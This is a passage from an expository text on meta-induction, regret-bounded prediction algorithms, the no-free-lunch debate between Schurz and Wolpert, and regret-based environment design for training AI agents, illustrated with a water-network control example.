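A limiting frequency does not guarantee successful prediction. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the frequency of 1s approaches one half, as the straight rule would estimate. But a forecaster who always predicts the more frequent event so far, and predicts 1 in a tie, is wrong every time, so making the opposite prediction each time would always be right.

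Reichenbach replied that if a clairvoyant kept succeeding, an inductive reasoner would notice and expect the success to continue. However, he did not show that the reasoner would then be as successful as the clairvoyant.

### From events to methods

*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) develops this reply by separating two levels of induction. Object-induction projects patterns in events, as the straight rule does, while meta-induction projects the success of methods. Meta-induction competes only with candidate methods, meaning those whose current advice and past record the agent can observe. Schurz argues that the agent loses nothing by this restriction, because it cannot use a method it has no access to.

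In each round of the comparison, every candidate method forecasts the next event as a number between 0 and 1, and the meta-inductive agent combines these forecasts into its own. After the event occurs, each forecast receives a loss between 0 and 1, such as its distance from the true value. The forecast's score is 1 minus this loss, and a method's success rate is its average score so far. The events can follow any sequence, even one that is nonrandom, irregular or unfavorable to the agent.

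In the water network, suppose the system sends a small test command each round to raise the pressure, and forecasts what the pressure will be a minute later, on a scale where 0.5 means no change. The three candidate methods are models of how the controls respond. The Familiar model forecasts 0.9, the Shifted model 0.7 and the Reversed model 0.1.

### Why copying the leader can fail

The obvious meta-inductive strategy is to copy whichever method has the highest success rate so far. This works well if one method eventually takes the lead for good, but it can fail badly if the lead keeps changing. Suppose one method always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and the agent copies the first whenever they are tied. If the events are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the agent is wrong in every round, even though each method is right half the time.

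Switching only when a rival is clearly ahead doesn't help. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* describes a simulation in which a cautious imitator of this kind faced four deceivers, methods that forecast wrongly when the imitator was copying them and correctly otherwise. The imitator got the first event right and every later one wrong, so its success rate fell towards zero, while the deceivers' success rates averaged three quarters.

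This sort of deception can happen without anyone intending it. A forecast that a share price will rise may lead so many investors to buy the share that a bubble forms and the price crashes. The forecaster then fails because people followed the forecast. An investor can limit this danger by spreading money over several shares, much as a meta-inductive agent can by spreading its reliance over several candidate methods.

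### The weighting formula

The agent forecasts a weighted average of the candidates' forecasts. After *n* rounds, a method with total score *S* gets the weight

*w* = exp(*η* × *S*), where *η* = √(8 ln *m* / (*n* + 1)).

Here *m* is the number of candidate methods and ln is the natural logarithm. Each method's share in the forecast is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. *η* controls how strongly differences in past success affect the shares. If *η* were very large, the agent would in effect copy the method with the best record. The formula lowers *η* as rounds accumulate, so a single result matters less when the record is long.

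Suppose the controls are reversed, and every test command is followed by a pressure of 0.1. Before the first round, all three models have a total score of 0 and equal weights, so the agent forecasts the plain average of their predictions, 0.57. The models' losses in that round are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so their scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 1. For the second round, *η* is 2.10, and the weights are exp(0.42) = 1.5, exp(0.84) = 2.3 and exp(2.10) = 8.1. This gives the Reversed model about two thirds of the total weight.

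| Round | Familiar model's share | Shifted model's share | Reversed model's share | Combined forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 13% | 19% | 68% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 5% | 11% | 84% | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Over these three rounds, the agent's average loss is 0.26 and the Reversed model's is 0, so the agent's regret rate (the best candidate's average success minus the agent's) is 0.26. The agent learns quickly here because the models disagree strongly and the controls behave the same way each time.

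### What the theorem guarantees

Schurz takes the central theorem from research on machine learning. If the loss function is convex, the regret rate after *n* rounds is at most

1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*),

whatever the events and whatever the candidate methods. Convexity means that the loss of an average of two forecasts is never greater than the average of their losses. Distance from the true value and squared distance both satisfy this. For three methods, the limit on the regret rate is 0.59 after 10 rounds, 0.19 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. Up to the third round it is above 1, which guarantees nothing, because no regret rate can exceed 1.

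Such a guarantee is easiest to explain with a different loss function. Suppose the events are 0 or 1, each method gives a probability for each, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Probabilities multiply over the rounds, so a method's total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. Suppose also that a Bayesian agent starts by giving each of three methods a probability of one third. The probability this agent gives to the sequence is the average of the three methods' probabilities, so it is at least a third of the highest one. The agent's total loss is therefore at most ln 3, or about 1.1, more than the best method's, however long the sequence is. Sterkenburg shows that this agent uses the exponential weights with *η* = 1. When the loss is the distance from the true value, the guarantee is weaker, and the regret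 rate shrinks as 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*.

This guarantee resembles minimax regret. If we treat every possible sequence of events as a state, the theorem limits the agent's regret relative to the best single candidate in the worst state. Sterkenburg points out that some strategy minimizes this worst-case regret, and that the exponential weights come close to the minimum. For convex, bounded losses in general, no strategy's guarantee can shrink faster than √(ln *m* / *n*). Maximin would again forecast 0.5 forever, whatever the evidence, because any other forecast could have a loss above 0.5.

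Since the guarantee holds for each sequence separately, it doesn't conflict with the "no free lunch" theorems, which average over all sequences. But it covers only regret, so if every candidate is bad, the agent may be bad too. Schurz therefore recommends applying meta-induction to the best candidates one can find and continuing to look for better ones.

An engineer who suspects that a particular model fits the fault can add it as a candidate without having to trust it. Going from three methods to four raises the limit after 100 rounds only from 0.19 to 0.21. If the suspicion is right, the agent will soon do almost as well as that model.

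Giving all methods the same weight at the start looks like the principle of insufficient reason applied to methods, and it has a similar weakness. If a developer accidentally lists the Familiar model five times, it starts with five sevenths of the weight. By the theorem, though, the regret rate with seven methods is still at most 0.25 after 100 rounds, and it shrinks towards zero. The duplication therefore mostly slows the agent's learning, whereas a duplicated state in the decision table can completely change a one-off choice.

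Reichenbach's dominance argument also applies here in a new form. Pettigrew (2024) explains in *Gerhard Schurz's Optimality Justifications* that in the long run the weighted method does at least as well as each original method in every world, and better in some. This holds only in the long run. In the three rounds above, an agent that followed the Reversed model from the start would have done better. The weighting formula also does not dominate every rival, because other ways of weighting by past success have the same long-run guarantee.

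### From forecasts to actions

To use meta-induction to choose actions, we can treat Hold, Reuse and Probe as the candidates and divide their payoffs by 100 to get scores between 0 and 1. The system can average forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1, but it cannot average leaving the valves alone with running the recovery procedure. It can instead choose an option at random, using each option's share as its probability. The same limit then applies to the expected regret rate, and the loss function no longer has to be convex.

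Suppose again that the controls are reversed, and that after each round the system can work out what every option would have paid. Its probabilities are then as follows:

| Round | Hold | Reuse | Probe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 20 |
| 2 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 25 |
| 3 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 28 |

The expected payoff rises towards the 40 that Hold would give, but the system has a 55 per cent chance of running Reuse at least once in these three rounds. The town might not accept that risk if a single run could do lasting damage.

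A developer who wants more protection can make Hold a trusted baseline. Ortner's survey *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* describes an algorithm, (A,B)-Prod, that combines a general-purpose learner A with a trusted baseline B. Here A is the meta-inductive agent and B is Hold. The expected total shortfall relative to Hold is then at most 2 ln 2, about 1.39 on the 0–1 scale or 139 points, however many rounds there are. Learning is slower, however, because the shortfall relative to A is only guaranteed to be at most 17 points per round over 1,000 rounds and 6 points per round over 10,000. For a run of 1,000 rounds, the algorithm starts with about 96 per cent of the weight on Hold. This keeps much of maximin's caution while still allowing the agent to learn, but the algorithm has to know how both A and B would have done in every round.

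Choosing at random works only if events don't react to the random choice. An attacker who could see which option the system had drawn before setting the controls could make it fail every time. Schurz avoids this assumption by dividing a group of agents in proportion to the shares, much as minimax regret would split a hundred networks between Reuse and Hold. The guarantee then applies to the group's actual average success, even against an adversary, and the added regret is at most 1/(2*k*) for *k* agents. For a hundred networks, that is at most half a point per round.

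For yes-or-no predictions, a single system can also avoid randomising, but the guarantee is weaker. The weighted majority algorithm multiplies a method's weight by a fixed factor after each mistake and follows the answer whose methods have more total weight. With a factor of one half and three methods, the number of mistakes is at most about 2.4 times the best method's number plus 4. When the best method makes 20 mistakes in 100 rounds, the system could therefore make as many as 52. No deterministic strategy can bring its regret rate to zero against every sequence, since an adversary can always make the strategy's next answer wrong.

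### Seeing only the chosen action's payoff

A system on a real network usually sees the result of the option it chose, but not the results of the others. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. The system has to try options that look worse occasionally, because otherwise it might never discover that one of them is better.

One algorithm for this, Exp3, chooses among all the options with equal probability in a small fraction of rounds and otherwise uses exponential weights. It also divides each observed score by its probability of choosing that option. If it had a 20 per cent chance of choosing Reuse and Reuse scored 0.6, it credits Reuse with 3. That is five times the actual score, but Reuse gets no credit in the four fifths of rounds when the system chooses something else, so its credit is correct on average.

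*Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* gives an upper limit of 2√((*e* − 1)*Kn* ln *K*) on the expected total regret of Exp3, which sees only the payoff of the option it chooses, for *K* options and *n* rounds. With three options, that is 0.48 per round over 100 rounds and 0.15 over 1,000. A system that sees every option's payoff and knows the number of rounds in advance can keep its expected regret per round below √(ln *K* / (2*n*)), which is 0.07 over 100 rounds and 0.02 over 1,000. Exp3's guarantee is therefore more than six times weaker, and for the first 22 rounds it guarantees nothing.

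The theorem for Exp3 also assumes that the payoffs in each round are fixed in advance, whatever the system does. This is often false for a machine that acts on physical equipment. Suppose Reuse scores 1 if the system also ran it in the previous round and 0 otherwise, while Hold always scores 0.4. If the random draws seldom select Reuse, it nearly always scores 0, its probability falls, and the system ends up choosing Hold. The regret measured on the actual sequence of events is tiny, because Reuse would have scored 0 in most rounds. But running Reuse throughout would have scored almost 1 per round.

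The regret rate compares the system's score with what each method would have scored on the events that actually happened. An engineer usually wants to know what would have happened if the system had followed that method from the beginning. The two comparisons agree when the system only forecasts the weather, but they can be very different when its commands determine the pressure it has to deal with in the next round. The same problem arises in the share-price example, because a forecaster's record from when few people followed the forecasts may be a poor guide to what happens when everybody does.

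### When a good record becomes a handicap

The standard benchmark is the best single method over the entire record, including the part from before conditions changed. Suppose the water system has completed 1,000 rounds with familiar controls and has seen every option's payoff. Reuse has a total score of 1,000, Probe 650 and Hold 400. The controls then reverse. Hold now gains 0.4 per round and Reuse gains nothing, so Hold needs 1,500 rounds to catch up with Reuse. For most of that time the system would almost always run Reuse and get the worst possible result.

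None of this violates the theorem. After all 2,500 rounds, Reuse and Hold have each averaged 0.4, and the system has averaged roughly the same. An agent that switched from Reuse to Hold when the fault occurred would have averaged 0.64, but the benchmark includes only single methods.

Stronger versions compete with sequences of methods. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* describes a variant of Exp3 whose total regret, relative to the best sequence with at most *s* changes of option, grows in proportion to √(*sKn* ln(*Kn*)). The regret rate still goes to zero as long as changes are rare compared with the number of rounds. A designer could also restart the record when a new kind of fault appears. This discards misleading evidence, but the system enters the new situation with equal weights and no guarantee for the first few rounds. It also needs some way to recognise that the situation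 is new.

### New methods keep arriving

The theorem above assumes a fixed list of candidate methods. In a later paper subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that such a theorem is not enough to justify induction, because people keep proposing new methods. A machine in service can also receive new methods. For example, after Reuse has failed for fifty rounds, an engineer might write Invert, the reversed recovery procedure, and send it to the system.

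Schurz proves that the long-run guarantee also holds for lists that grow without limit, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. The fixed-list formula shows roughly why. If the number of methods *m* doubled every round, ln *m* would grow in proportion to *n*, so √(ln *m* / *n*) would not approach zero. If *m* grew in proportion to *n*², it still would. Engineers adding methods by hand are unlikely to exceed this limit, but a program that generates its own methods might.

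A less mathematical difficulty is how to score a newcomer for the rounds it missed. If Invert scores zero for each missed round, it might take a long time to gain much weight. Scoring it on how it would have done is fairer, but the engineer wrote it knowing the past results, and with enough effort one can write a method to fit any past results. Such a record is worth less than one from forecasts made in advance, but the weighting formula treats them the same.

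### Equal records, different advice

Schurz aims to justify ordinary scientific induction in two steps. He first justifies meta-induction, which the theorem supports without any assumption about the world. Meta-induction then favours inductive methods, because they have so far been more successful than alternatives such as astrology.

Sterkenburg accepts much of this but thinks the second step needs more evidence than Schurz provides. Suppose scientific induction has 40 per cent of the weight, and many weaker methods that all predict the opposite share the other 60 per cent. The meta-inductive forecast will then be closer to theirs. Schurz can rule this out only if induction has been so much more successful that it has nearly all the weight. Even then, Sterkenburg argues, we are justified in following induction only for now, because its record could get worse. Schurz (2024) responds in *Meta-inductive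 Justification of Inductive Generalizations* with a meta-inductive method meant to justify general conclusions and not only the next predictions.

Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, doubts that the second step justifies induction even for now. A coin toss may happen to give the same answer as careful reasoning, but that doesn't justify tossing coins. Likewise, induction does not inherit meta-induction's justification just because the two currently agree. The objection matters less for the water system than for Hume's problem, because the system can use the weighted forecast directly.

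Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, raises two further problems with the second step. One is the identification problem: we must know which methods are inductive before we can compare their record with that of other methods. Schurz and Paul Thorn had suggested using John Norton's theory to identify them. On that theory, particular facts about a subject determine which inferences about it are good. Bakshi replies that Norton's theory and meta-induction can disagree. Marie Curie's inference about the crystal form of radium chloride was good by Norton's standard, because background facts about crystals supported it, but it had no better record of success than other methods when she made it. An artificial agent can mostly ignore this problem, since it needs to know its methods' records, not whether the methods are inductive.

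The indetermination problem is harder to ignore. For any inductive method, there is another whose output has been the same until now but will differ in the next round. Philosophers call methods of the second kind Goodman methods, after Nelson Goodman, whose invented colour word "grue" applies to green things observed before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. The two methods have identical records, so meta-induction cannot give the inductive one more weight.

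Schurz had already discussed Goodman methods, pointing out that nobody uses them and that an agent with finite resources can consider only finitely many methods. He also reports a theorem that an agent tracking only a few basic methods can do as well in the long run as any method that switches between them, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In earlier work he proposed choosing simpler methods for the agent's list. Bakshi objects that excluding complicated methods in advance amounts to assuming that the world won't behave as they predict, which is the kind of inductive assumption Schurz wanted to avoid. The switching theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it limits regret over many rounds and leaves open what to forecast in the round where two methods first disagree.

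An AI system faces that round when a new kind of fault occurs. "The controls always work normally" and "the controls work normally until this fault, then run backwards" have equally good records up to the fault. In the water network, the second method happens to be right, odd as it looks. If these are the only two candidates, the system's first forecast is 0.5, halfway between 0.9 and 0.1, as it would be if the system gave the two states equal probabilities. If the developer lists another method that forecasts reversal and has an equally good record, the first forecast falls to 0.37.

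The first result separates the two original methods, but less when the record is long. After 1,000 earlier rounds, it raises the correct method's share from 50 to only about 51 per cent. If the system restarts the record when the fault begins, the same result raises the share to 79 per cent.

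## Why equal probabilities can make past success count for nothing

Meta-induction relies on past success, but under the principle of insufficient reason, past success may be no evidence of future success. If the system gives every possible sequence of events the same probability, even a long run of successes doesn't change the probability of another. If it instead gives every frequency of success the same probability, it learns quickly from such a run.

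### Eight sequences or four frequencies

Suppose the water system can test its recovery procedure three times on a rig. Each test succeeds (1) or fails (0), so there are eight possible sequences of results. A prior is a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence. The state-uniform prior treats each complete sequence as a state and gives every sequence the same probability, 1/8. If the first two tests succeed, only 111 and 110 remain. They are equally likely, so the third test has a one-half chance of success, the same chance it had before any testing.

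The system could instead apply the principle to the number of successes, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. This is the frequency-uniform prior, and it gives each number a probability of 1/4. Only one sequence has three successes, so 111 gets the whole 1/4, while 110, 101 and 011 have two successes each and get 1/12 apiece. After two successes, the probability of a third is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

More generally, after *k* successes in *n* tests, the probability of success in the next test is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 1,000 successes in a row it gives 99.9 per cent, whereas the state-uniform prior still gives 50 per cent.

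Which prediction methods work well also depends on which of the two priors is used. In the table below, Repeat predicts that each result will be the same as the last one, and Switch predicts that it will be different. Both predict success in the first test.

| Sequence | State-uniform probability | Frequency-uniform probability | Hits by Repeat | Hits by Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3 | 1 |
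| 110 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 0 | 2 |
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 | 0 |

Under the state-uniform prior, every way of predicting, including Repeat and Switch, averages 1.5 hits, because in each round half of the remaining sequences continue with a success and half with a failure. Under the frequency-uniform prior, Repeat averages 1.83 hits and Switch 1.17.

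This can affect what the system does. Suppose the payoffs are again 100 if the procedure works, 0 if it fails and 40 for Hold. Under the state-uniform prior, running the procedure has an expected payoff of 50 whatever the past results, so the system would run it even after a thousand failures in a row. Under the rule of succession, a single failure lowers the chance of success to one third and the expected payoff to about 33, so the system chooses Hold.

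As with the split columns for Reversed, the result depends on what counts as a state, but here that choice also determines whether the system can learn from evidence. Schurz points out that no amount of evidence changes the predictions a state-uniform prior gives, which makes it an exception to a common Bayesian reply to worries about priors, that enough evidence will bring different priors together.

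Neither the state-uniform prior nor the frequency-uniform prior is neutral. In 1,000 tests, about 99.9 per cent of all possible sequences have between 450 and 550 successes, so a system with the state-uniform prior is almost certain, before any test, that the procedure will work about half the time. The frequency-uniform prior gives that range a probability of only about 10 per cent, but it strongly favours some sequences over others. In 20 tests, it gives an unbroken run of successes a probability of 1 in 21, and any particular sequence with ten successes a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. In the lecture slides *Metainduction*, Schurz (2020) concludes that "all priors are biased in some respect".

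The frequency-uniform prior also lets a system learn only the frequency of success, not patterns in the order of results. If 1,000 tests alternate between success and failure, the rule of succession gives success on the next test a probability of 501/1,002, or one half, so a system using this rule would never learn to predict the alternation.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert, now at the Santa Fe Institute, proved results of this kind for learning in general. They are known as no-free-lunch theorems, because a method that does well in some possible worlds has to pay for it in others. Schurz and Thorn (2017), in *A Priori Advantages of Meta-Induction and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, prove a version for repeated prediction. It has three conditions:

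- The prior is state-uniform.
- No method is clairvoyant, so predictions depend on future events only through what the past reveals about them.
- The loss function is weakly homogeneous, which means that a prediction's losses, added up over all possible events, come to the same total whatever the prediction is.

Under these conditions, every method has the same expected success rate, 1 − *c*/*r*, where *c* is a forecast's total loss across all possible events and *r* is the number of those events. Suppose the events are 0 and 1 and the loss is the distance between forecast and event. A forecast of 0.9 loses 0.1 if the event is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0. A forecast of 0.5 loses 0.5 either way. Every possible forecast has a total loss of 1, so every method has an expected success rate of one half.

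Under the state-uniform prior, each of the *r* events has probability 1/*r* in the next round, whatever has happened so far. Any prediction therefore has an expected loss of *c*/*r* in every round, so the expected average loss over all rounds is also *c*/*r*.

Wolpert's original theorem concludes that all methods have the same probability of each possible loss, not only the same average loss. This stronger conclusion needs a stronger condition on the loss function. For each possible loss, the number of events that produce it must be the same whatever the prediction. Scoring predictions as right or wrong meets this condition, but scoring them by distance does not, because a forecast of 0.5 always loses 0.5, while a forecast of 1 loses either 0 or 1.

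With graded events, even the weaker condition usually fails. Suppose the pressure after a test command can be 0.1, 0.7 or 0.9, the values that the three models of the controls predict. If these are equally likely, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.27, compared with 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.47 for 0.1. The methods no longer tie, but the record still makes no difference, because 0.7 is the best forecast whatever happened before. The state-uniform prior therefore makes the record worthless even when the condition on losses, which makes all the methods equally good, fails.

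Machine-learning researchers often reply that the real world is plainly more regular than this prior implies. Schurz and Thorn object that this reply is circular in the way Hume described, because all the evidence for regularity comes from the past. A believer in anti-induction could likewise argue that because anti-induction has always failed so far, it will succeed from now on.

### Does the theorem assume a uniform prior?

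Schurz and Thorn wrote that Wolpert "seems to assume" that the state-uniform prior has a special standing. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) calls this "simply wrong". He regards the sum of a method's results over all possible worlds as a mathematical tool that involves no claim about which worlds are likely. He also argues that anyone who prefers one method to another must say in what way the real world isn't uniform, not only that it isn't.

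Wolpert supports this with a version of the theorem that averages over priors instead of worlds. If method A does better than method B under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the others. So allowing non-uniform priors does not by itself give A an advantage.

Schurz answers that an unweighted sum gives every world equal weight, and that averaging over all priors assumes a uniform prior over the priors themselves. His example is a single event that is either 0 or 1. Averaging over every possible probability of a 1, from 0 to 1, gives one half.

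This illustration is too simple to settle the matter, because the result depends on which priors we average over. If every event in a sequence has the same unknown probability, averaging over its possible values gives the frequency-uniform prior, under which two successes raise the chance of a third to 3/4. But Schurz's conclusion holds if we average over all priors on complete sequences, as Wolpert does. For the three tests on the rig, a prior is any list of eight probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is symmetric across the eight sequences, so each sequence has an average probability of 1/8. A method's expected number of hits, averaged over all these priors, is therefore 1.5, the same as under the state-uniform prior.

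Whether this is an assumption depends on how we use the result. The theorem is a statement about sums, so it holds whatever we believe about the world. But the system on the rig has to decide how much to rely on Repeat, and a sum over eight sequences is relevant to that decision only if the system treats them as equally likely. Wolpert doesn't ask it to do so, and he thinks the theorems should make us look for weak and reasonable assumptions under which learning works.

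Wolpert also argues that statistical physics conflicts with the frequency-uniform prior, which he takes Schurz to recommend. In a simple model of a magnet, each spin points up or down, and physicists give every arrangement of the spins the same probability. Nearly all of these arrangements have about half the spins pointing up, so the possible frequencies of up spins are far from equally likely. Wolpert says thousands of experiments support this. Schurz replies that he never recommended the frequency-uniform prior, and that a prior is a degree of belief held before any evidence, whereas the physics is about how particles behave. One could add that a physicist who gave every possible sequence of experimental results the same probability could not have learned anything about spins from them.

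Wolpert also argues against rewarding past success. Cross-validation is a standard technique that tests several methods on held-back data and then uses the one that did best. Wolpert imagines an opposite technique that uses the one that did worst. He proves that under some priors the opposite technique beats tossing a coin, while cross-validation does worse than a coin. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 shows how this can happen, since copying the leader was wrong every time. Schurz accepts the result but replies that a meta-inductive agent can add the opposite technique to its candidate methods and so do as well as that technique in the long run.

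### Gains that the average hides

Meta-induction does at least as well in the long run as every candidate method, and better than many of them in some sequences. Schurz and Thorn explain that its average is still no higher than theirs, because the state-uniform prior gives a total probability of zero to the sequences in which meta-induction gains on them. For example, the probability that the first *n* tests all succeed is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The prior also gives a total probability of zero to the sequences with a long-run frequency of successes other than one half, and to the sequences that a computer program could generate.

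Meta-induction nevertheless has this advantage in uncountably many sequences. Schurz and Thorn propose as a minimum requirement that a prior should give the set of these sequences a positive probability, however small. Someone who really believed in the state-uniform prior could reject this requirement, but a system can meet it with very little added loss. Suppose the system gives 99 per cent of its confidence to the state-uniform prior and 1 per cent to the frequency-uniform prior, and updates these shares in the usual Bayesian way. After 10 successes in a row, it gives the next success a probability of 70 per cent, and after 20, 95 per cent. If the results have no pattern, its total logarithmic loss is at most 0.01 higher than that of the state-uniform prior alone, however many tests there are. This is a simple case of meta-induction in which the candidate methods are priors. Schurz notes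 that the candidates can include any prior, even the state-uniform one.

Over a short run, meta-induction has no guaranteed advantage. To see what it does gain, Schurz and Thorn computed the scores of five methods on all 1,048,576 binary sequences of 20 rounds. With distance as the loss, the highest possible total score is 20. The methods are:

- Majority, which predicts whichever event has been more frequent so far, or 0.5 if they are tied.
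- Minority, which predicts the opposite of Majority.
- Always 0.5.
- Copy the leader, which follows whichever of the other three has the best record.
- Weighted, a form of meta-induction that weights each of those three by how far its total score exceeds the agent's own, and ignores any that are behind.

Grouped into wider bands, the percentages of sequences in which each method reached a given score are:

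| Total score | Majority | Minority | Always 0.5 | Copy the leader | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 0 | 13.2 | 0 |
| 8 to just below 10 | 34.0 | 28.5 | 0 | 31.2 | 60.0 |
| Exactly 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 100 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Above 10, up to 12 | 28.5 | 34.0 | 0 | 31.9 | 26.7 |
| Above 12, up to 15 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 0 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Above 15 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| **Average score** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

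Every method averages 10, as the theorem requires. But Weighted never scores below 8, whereas Majority can fall below 6 and Copy the leader below 2. Weighted also scores above 15 almost as often as Majority. It combines most of Majority's success in regular sequences with much of the safety of always forecasting 0.5.

The tradeoff is that Weighted scores slightly below 10 in 60 per cent of all sequences. A system designed to do at least as well as chance as often as possible should always forecast 0.5. The need to avoid very low scores while still exploiting any regularity would be a reason to choose Weighted.

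The table also bears on Roger White's 2015 argument that induction is reliable because sequences that favour it far outnumber those that don't. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) contrasts this claim with Wolpert's result. If a sequence favours induction when Majority scores above 10, the figures don't support White, since Majority scores above 10 in 43.5 per cent of sequences and below 10 in 47.6 per cent.

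Schurz and Thorn (2024), in *Escaping the No Free Lunch Theorem*, repeat the computation with a sixth method, the exponential weights from the previous section. These avoid large losses more reliably than the simpler weights but gain less from regular sequences. All six methods again average 10. Their average regret relative to the best method in each sequence is also the same, because it equals the average best score minus 10. Meta-induction therefore limits the maximum regret but doesn't reduce the average. If the loss is the squared distance, the average scores differ, and always forecasting 0.5 has the highest.

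The results look very different when Schurz and Thorn sort the sequences by the share of 1s:

| Share of 1s | Majority | Minority | Always 0.5 | Copy the leader | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% or 90–100% | 17.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 10–20% or 80–90% | 15.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 20–30% or 70–80% | 13.4 | 6.6 | 10 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 11.2 | 8.8 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
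| 40–60% | 8.8 | 11.2 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| **Average with equal weight for each range of frequencies** | 13.3 | 6.7 | 10 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

Minority does best in the balanced sequences because whichever event is ahead at some point has to lose its lead by the end. These sequences are by far the most numerous, so they dominate the state-uniform average. When every range of frequencies counts equally, Majority and both forms of meta-induction do much better than chance. Majority does best of the three because it doesn't use any rounds to find out which method to trust.

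Wolpert accepts that meta-induction has advantages of this kind. His theorem concerns each method's average in isolation, so one method can still have an advantage when we compare two world by world. For instance, A might beat B by a little in most worlds while B beats A by a lot in a few. But he says that under the usual forms of Bayesian decision theory, such comparisons are no reason to prefer a method. The remaining dispute is close to the choice between two rules from earlier sections. A system that maximises its expected score under equal probabilities has no reason to prefer meta-induction here, but one that aims to limit its largest regret does.

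### A record that may not carry over

Suppose the recovery procedure has worked in 1,000 earlier faults, and then a new kind of fault occurs. The state-uniform prior gives the procedure a one-half chance of working, the same as it would for another familiar fault. The rule of succession gives 99.9 per cent, because it ignores the order of the results and treats the new fault as one more case in the series. Neither prior can represent the system's uncertainty about whether the old and new faults belong in the same series.

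The system can express it with two candidate methods. Carry Over applies the rule of succession to the whole record. Fresh Start makes the same predictions until the new fault occurs, then applies the rule only to results from then on. If the system weights the two methods equally, the procedure has a 75 per cent chance of working the first time.

If the procedure fails, Bayesian updating cuts Carry Over's share from 50 to 0.2 per cent, because failure had a probability of only about one in a thousand under Carry Over. The chance of success next time falls to 33 per cent. If the procedure works, Carry Over's share rises to 67 per cent and the chance of success next time to 89 per cent. With the same payoffs as on the rig, the system would therefore try the procedure once, and hold after a failure. One result changes the shares far more here than with the distance-based weights in the previous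 section.

The equal shares again come from the principle of insufficient reason, and they can affect the first choice. If Hold were worth 60 instead of 40, the system should try the procedure only if Carry Over's share were above about 20 per cent. The 1,000 earlier results can't help it set that share, because the two candidates, like Goodman methods, have identical records.

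## How AI agents trained by each rule perform in unseen environments

A developer can build a decision rule into an AI agent by choosing the simulated environments it practises in. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more of them. A policy is a complete plan for how to respond to anything the agent observes. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that three ways of choosing the practice environments correspond to three of the rules for total ignorance.

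Here an option is a policy, and a state is one fully specified environment, which researchers call a level. The payoff is the return, the total reward the policy collects in that level. The developer leaves some features of the environment unspecified, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program sets them.

| Training method | Levels the agent practises in | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
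| Domain randomisation | Random ones, with every setting equally likely | Insufficient reason |
| Worst-case training | Those where its current policy gets the lowest return | Maximin |
| Regret-based training | Those where its current policy falls furthest short of the best policy | Minimax regret |

The rule determines which policy the training favours. Once deployed, the agent runs that policy without calculating averages, minima or regrets.

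### Training the water system

Suppose a developer trains the water system on three levels, Familiar, Shifted and Reversed, without letting it observe which one it is in. Under domain randomisation, the levels appear equally often. Reuse has the highest average payoff, so the system learns to run the recovery procedure. Under worst-case training, the program always picks the level with the lowest payoff for the current policy. That level is Reversed for both Reuse and Probe, so the system trains in Reversed until it learns to hold.

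Regret-based training can cycle. If the system runs Reuse, its largest regret is 40, in Reversed, so the program picks Reversed and the system learns to hold. Holding has a regret of 60 in Familiar, so the program switches to Familiar and the system goes back to Reuse. The cycle can stop only if both sides randomise. If the system uses the 60–40 mixture of Reuse and Hold from the section on minimax regret, and the program picks Familiar 40 per cent of the time and Reversed otherwise, neither can gain by changing, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The mixture leaves out Probe, so this training never settles on Probe.

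### How PAIRED estimates regret

To calculate regret, the program has to know the highest return anyone could get in each level. It can read this from a table with three options, but in a maze it would need the best possible policy, which is what the training is supposed to find. Dennis and colleagues get around this by using a second agent as a stand-in for the best policy. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three programs together. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to use, the antagonist is a second agent with the same task, and the adversary builds the levels. Training repeats these steps:

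1. The adversary builds a level. In a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist each receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three adjust their policies accordingly.

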